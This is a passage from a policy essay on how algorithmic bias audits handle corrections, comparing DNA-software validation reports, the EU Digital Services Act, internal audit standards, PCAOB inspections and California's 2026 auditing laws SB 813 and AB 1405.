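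No report ruled out any type of sample because of the failures it found, or described a failure as unacceptable. The Maryland State Police recorded false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", though it had never stated what error rate it would accept. New York City's laboratory wrote in one report that false positives were "not a failure of STRmix". In another, it relied on trained analysts to notice and correct certain errors but did not test whether they could. The same report gives some reason to doubt that they could, because analysts had underestimated the number of people who contributed DNA in 25 of 40 five-person samples.

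The researchers trace these gaps to the standard's wording. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of analysts' mistakes, and a laboratory can do both without deciding what counts as a bad result. The standard also doesn't clearly specify who must do the testing. Colorado's report carries the software developer's copyright, and according to a memo at the front, the developer submitted the summary and data.

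In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the limits set by the laboratories' own tests. A laboratory that sets no limits gives a judge less reason to exclude its evidence. The study doesn't show that this was anyone's motive. It covers only five reports and interprets them generously by design, so it shows what the standard permits, not what most laboratories do. But a company with a duty to correct its hiring tool would have a similar reason to prefer an audit that never calls a result a failure. A standard for bias audits should therefore require auditors to state in advance what result is acceptable and then record a pass or a fail.

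### Rules that separate the auditor from the client

The EU's Digital Services Act has some of the most developed rules on auditor independence. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to sell any in the 12 months after it. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. However, the platform still chooses and pays the auditor.

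The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the auditor's recommendations must address specific issues found in the audit and explain their impact. A platform that receives a plain "positive" doesn't have to respond, so clients have the most reason to press for that opinion. The detailed rules on EUR-Lex also require the period covered by each audit to begin where the previous one ended, so a platform can't make a correction, let it lapse and have only the months when it was in place examined.

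These rules deal with an auditor that sells consulting, but they work less well when an auditor recommends a measure and returns the next year to assess it. The ban on other services doesn't apply, because recommending is part of the audit. If the auditor finds that the measure failed, it has to admit to its client that it gave bad advice.

Auditors can depend on companies for computing power as well as money. An article on a California senator's website reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate a security incident involving the company (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*). That investigation wasn't about discrimination, but any auditor who can't afford to run a model thousands of times may need the same kind of help. A law can reduce this dependence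 by requiring companies to provide access.

### Returning to check the correction

Corporate internal auditors already have a routine for follow-up. The Institute of Internal Auditors' global standards, in force since January 2025, require them to confirm that managers have carried out the agreed actions. If managers miss a deadline, the auditors must obtain and record an explanation. A chief auditor who believes that managers are accepting too much risk must raise it with senior management and, if that fails, with the board. This routine keeps findings from being forgotten, but escalation stops at the board, which can leave a disparity in place without rejected applicants ever hearing about it.

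The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the firms that audit US public companies, uses the threat of publicity instead. When it inspects a firm, it publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, usually without naming the client. But under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, it must keep its criticisms of the firm's quality-control system private if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise, the board can publish them.

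Groves and colleagues suggest creating a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee algorithm auditors. It could examine a sample of each auditor's work, which would make lenient auditors more likely to be caught. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a levy on public companies and brokers, so it doesn't depend on winning business from the firms it inspects.

The 12-month rule could also apply to companies that use automated systems. A regulator would keep a disparity confidential while the company corrected it, and publish the finding if the company did not. Companies would then have less reason to avoid testing, and more reason to correct disparities than under New York's rule, which requires immediate publication whether or not they correct anything. But the harm could continue while the finding was confidential. Over a year, the invented tool would advance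 192 fewer women than men, and none of the rejected women could use the finding. For hiring tools, a period of three or six months would be easier to defend. The regulator, not the company, would also have to judge whether the correction was good enough.

### California's 2026 laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither law obliges auditors to require corrective action, although an early version of one came close to doing so.

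That version of Senate Bill 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), each body needed a plan for the "remediation of postcertification noncompliance" and had to withdraw certification from models that failed its requirements. In return, developers of certified models would have had a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of these bodies and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. The certifiers would have had real influence over developers, but the defence would have caused injured people to lose claims. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a later version weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

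The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither the defence nor the duties to remediate and decertify. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge market rates, but their pay cannot depend on the results. No company has to hire one, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. The organizations' annual reports to the state cover their methods, governance and funding, but not their findings. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the agency's standards is relevant but not conclusive.

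The companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, requires more of auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Starting in 2029, only registered auditors may assess the controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. For each deficiency, the auditor must describe measures that would reasonably address it, "if appropriate". The auditor must also disclose any gaps in its access to evidence, a requirement that would have exposed some of the problems in New York. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and the law does not require the client to publish it, send it to a regulator or adopt any of the measures.

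The law also bars auditors from evaluating a system or process that they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the client. An auditor who retrained a hiring model could not then audit it, but one who only advised the vendor to drop the penalty for employment gaps probably could, though the boundary is unclear. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law forbids them to seek or accept one only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can still work on it hoping for an offer soon after it ends.

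The software industry objected to both bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports the Business Software Alliance's concern that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards future audit requirements. If she is right, California has regulated auditors before deciding what should follow from their findings.

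The table compares how four sets of rules handle a correction.

| Rules | Who pays the auditor or inspector | Who proposes the correction | Who must check it | If nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Platform | Auditor, then platform | Next annual auditor | Platform must give reasons; European Commission can act |
| Internal audit standards | Company | Managers or internal auditors | Internal auditors | Chief auditor can take it to the board |
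| PCAOB inspections | Mostly public companies and brokers, through a levy | Audit firm | PCAOB | PCAOB can publish its criticisms |
| California's AB 1405 | Company | Auditor, "if appropriate" | Nobody | No consequence under this law |

### Verify, recommend or decide

Lawmakers who want to require a remedy must decide how much of it to entrust to auditors. The most cautious option is to have auditors only verify. The law sets the test and the threshold, the auditor reports a pass or a fail, and the company finds its own solution. Auditors then have no advice to defend or repairs to sell, and their results are easier to compare. But an auditor who has spent weeks studying a model may know exactly what is wrong with it and be unable to tell the client. A small employer would then have to pay a second expert to find the same problem.

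An auditor who also recommends can save that expense, and a written recommendation makes inaction easier to see. Upstart's monitor reported a low approval ratio and also found a specific alternative, so Upstart had to explain why it would not accept the resulting loss of accuracy. The main safeguard is to have a different auditor check the result. That may be difficult in a small market. If Fathom was right that few organisations are qualified, the same firms would soon be checking each other's advice and might hesitate to criticise it.

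Neither kind of auditor has the authority to decide how much accuracy a lender must give up, or whether an employer's justification is good enough. The case for leaving these decisions to a regulator is that they weigh one group's interests against another's, and a firm paid by one side should not make them. A regulator can also treat similar companies alike and order a correction. But it needs staff and the will to act. New York's regulator overlooked most of the potential violations the state's auditors found, and US federal agencies have retreated from disparate impact.

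A regulator would need less capacity if it ruled only on disputes. If 1,000 audits a year produced 400 findings, and companies accepted the recommended correction for 350, the regulator would decide the other 50. One auditor could recommend a correction, a second could verify it, and the regulator could step in if the company refused or the correction failed. Each system would then require two audit fees, which a vendor with 200 customers could pay more easily than an employer with 20 applicants.
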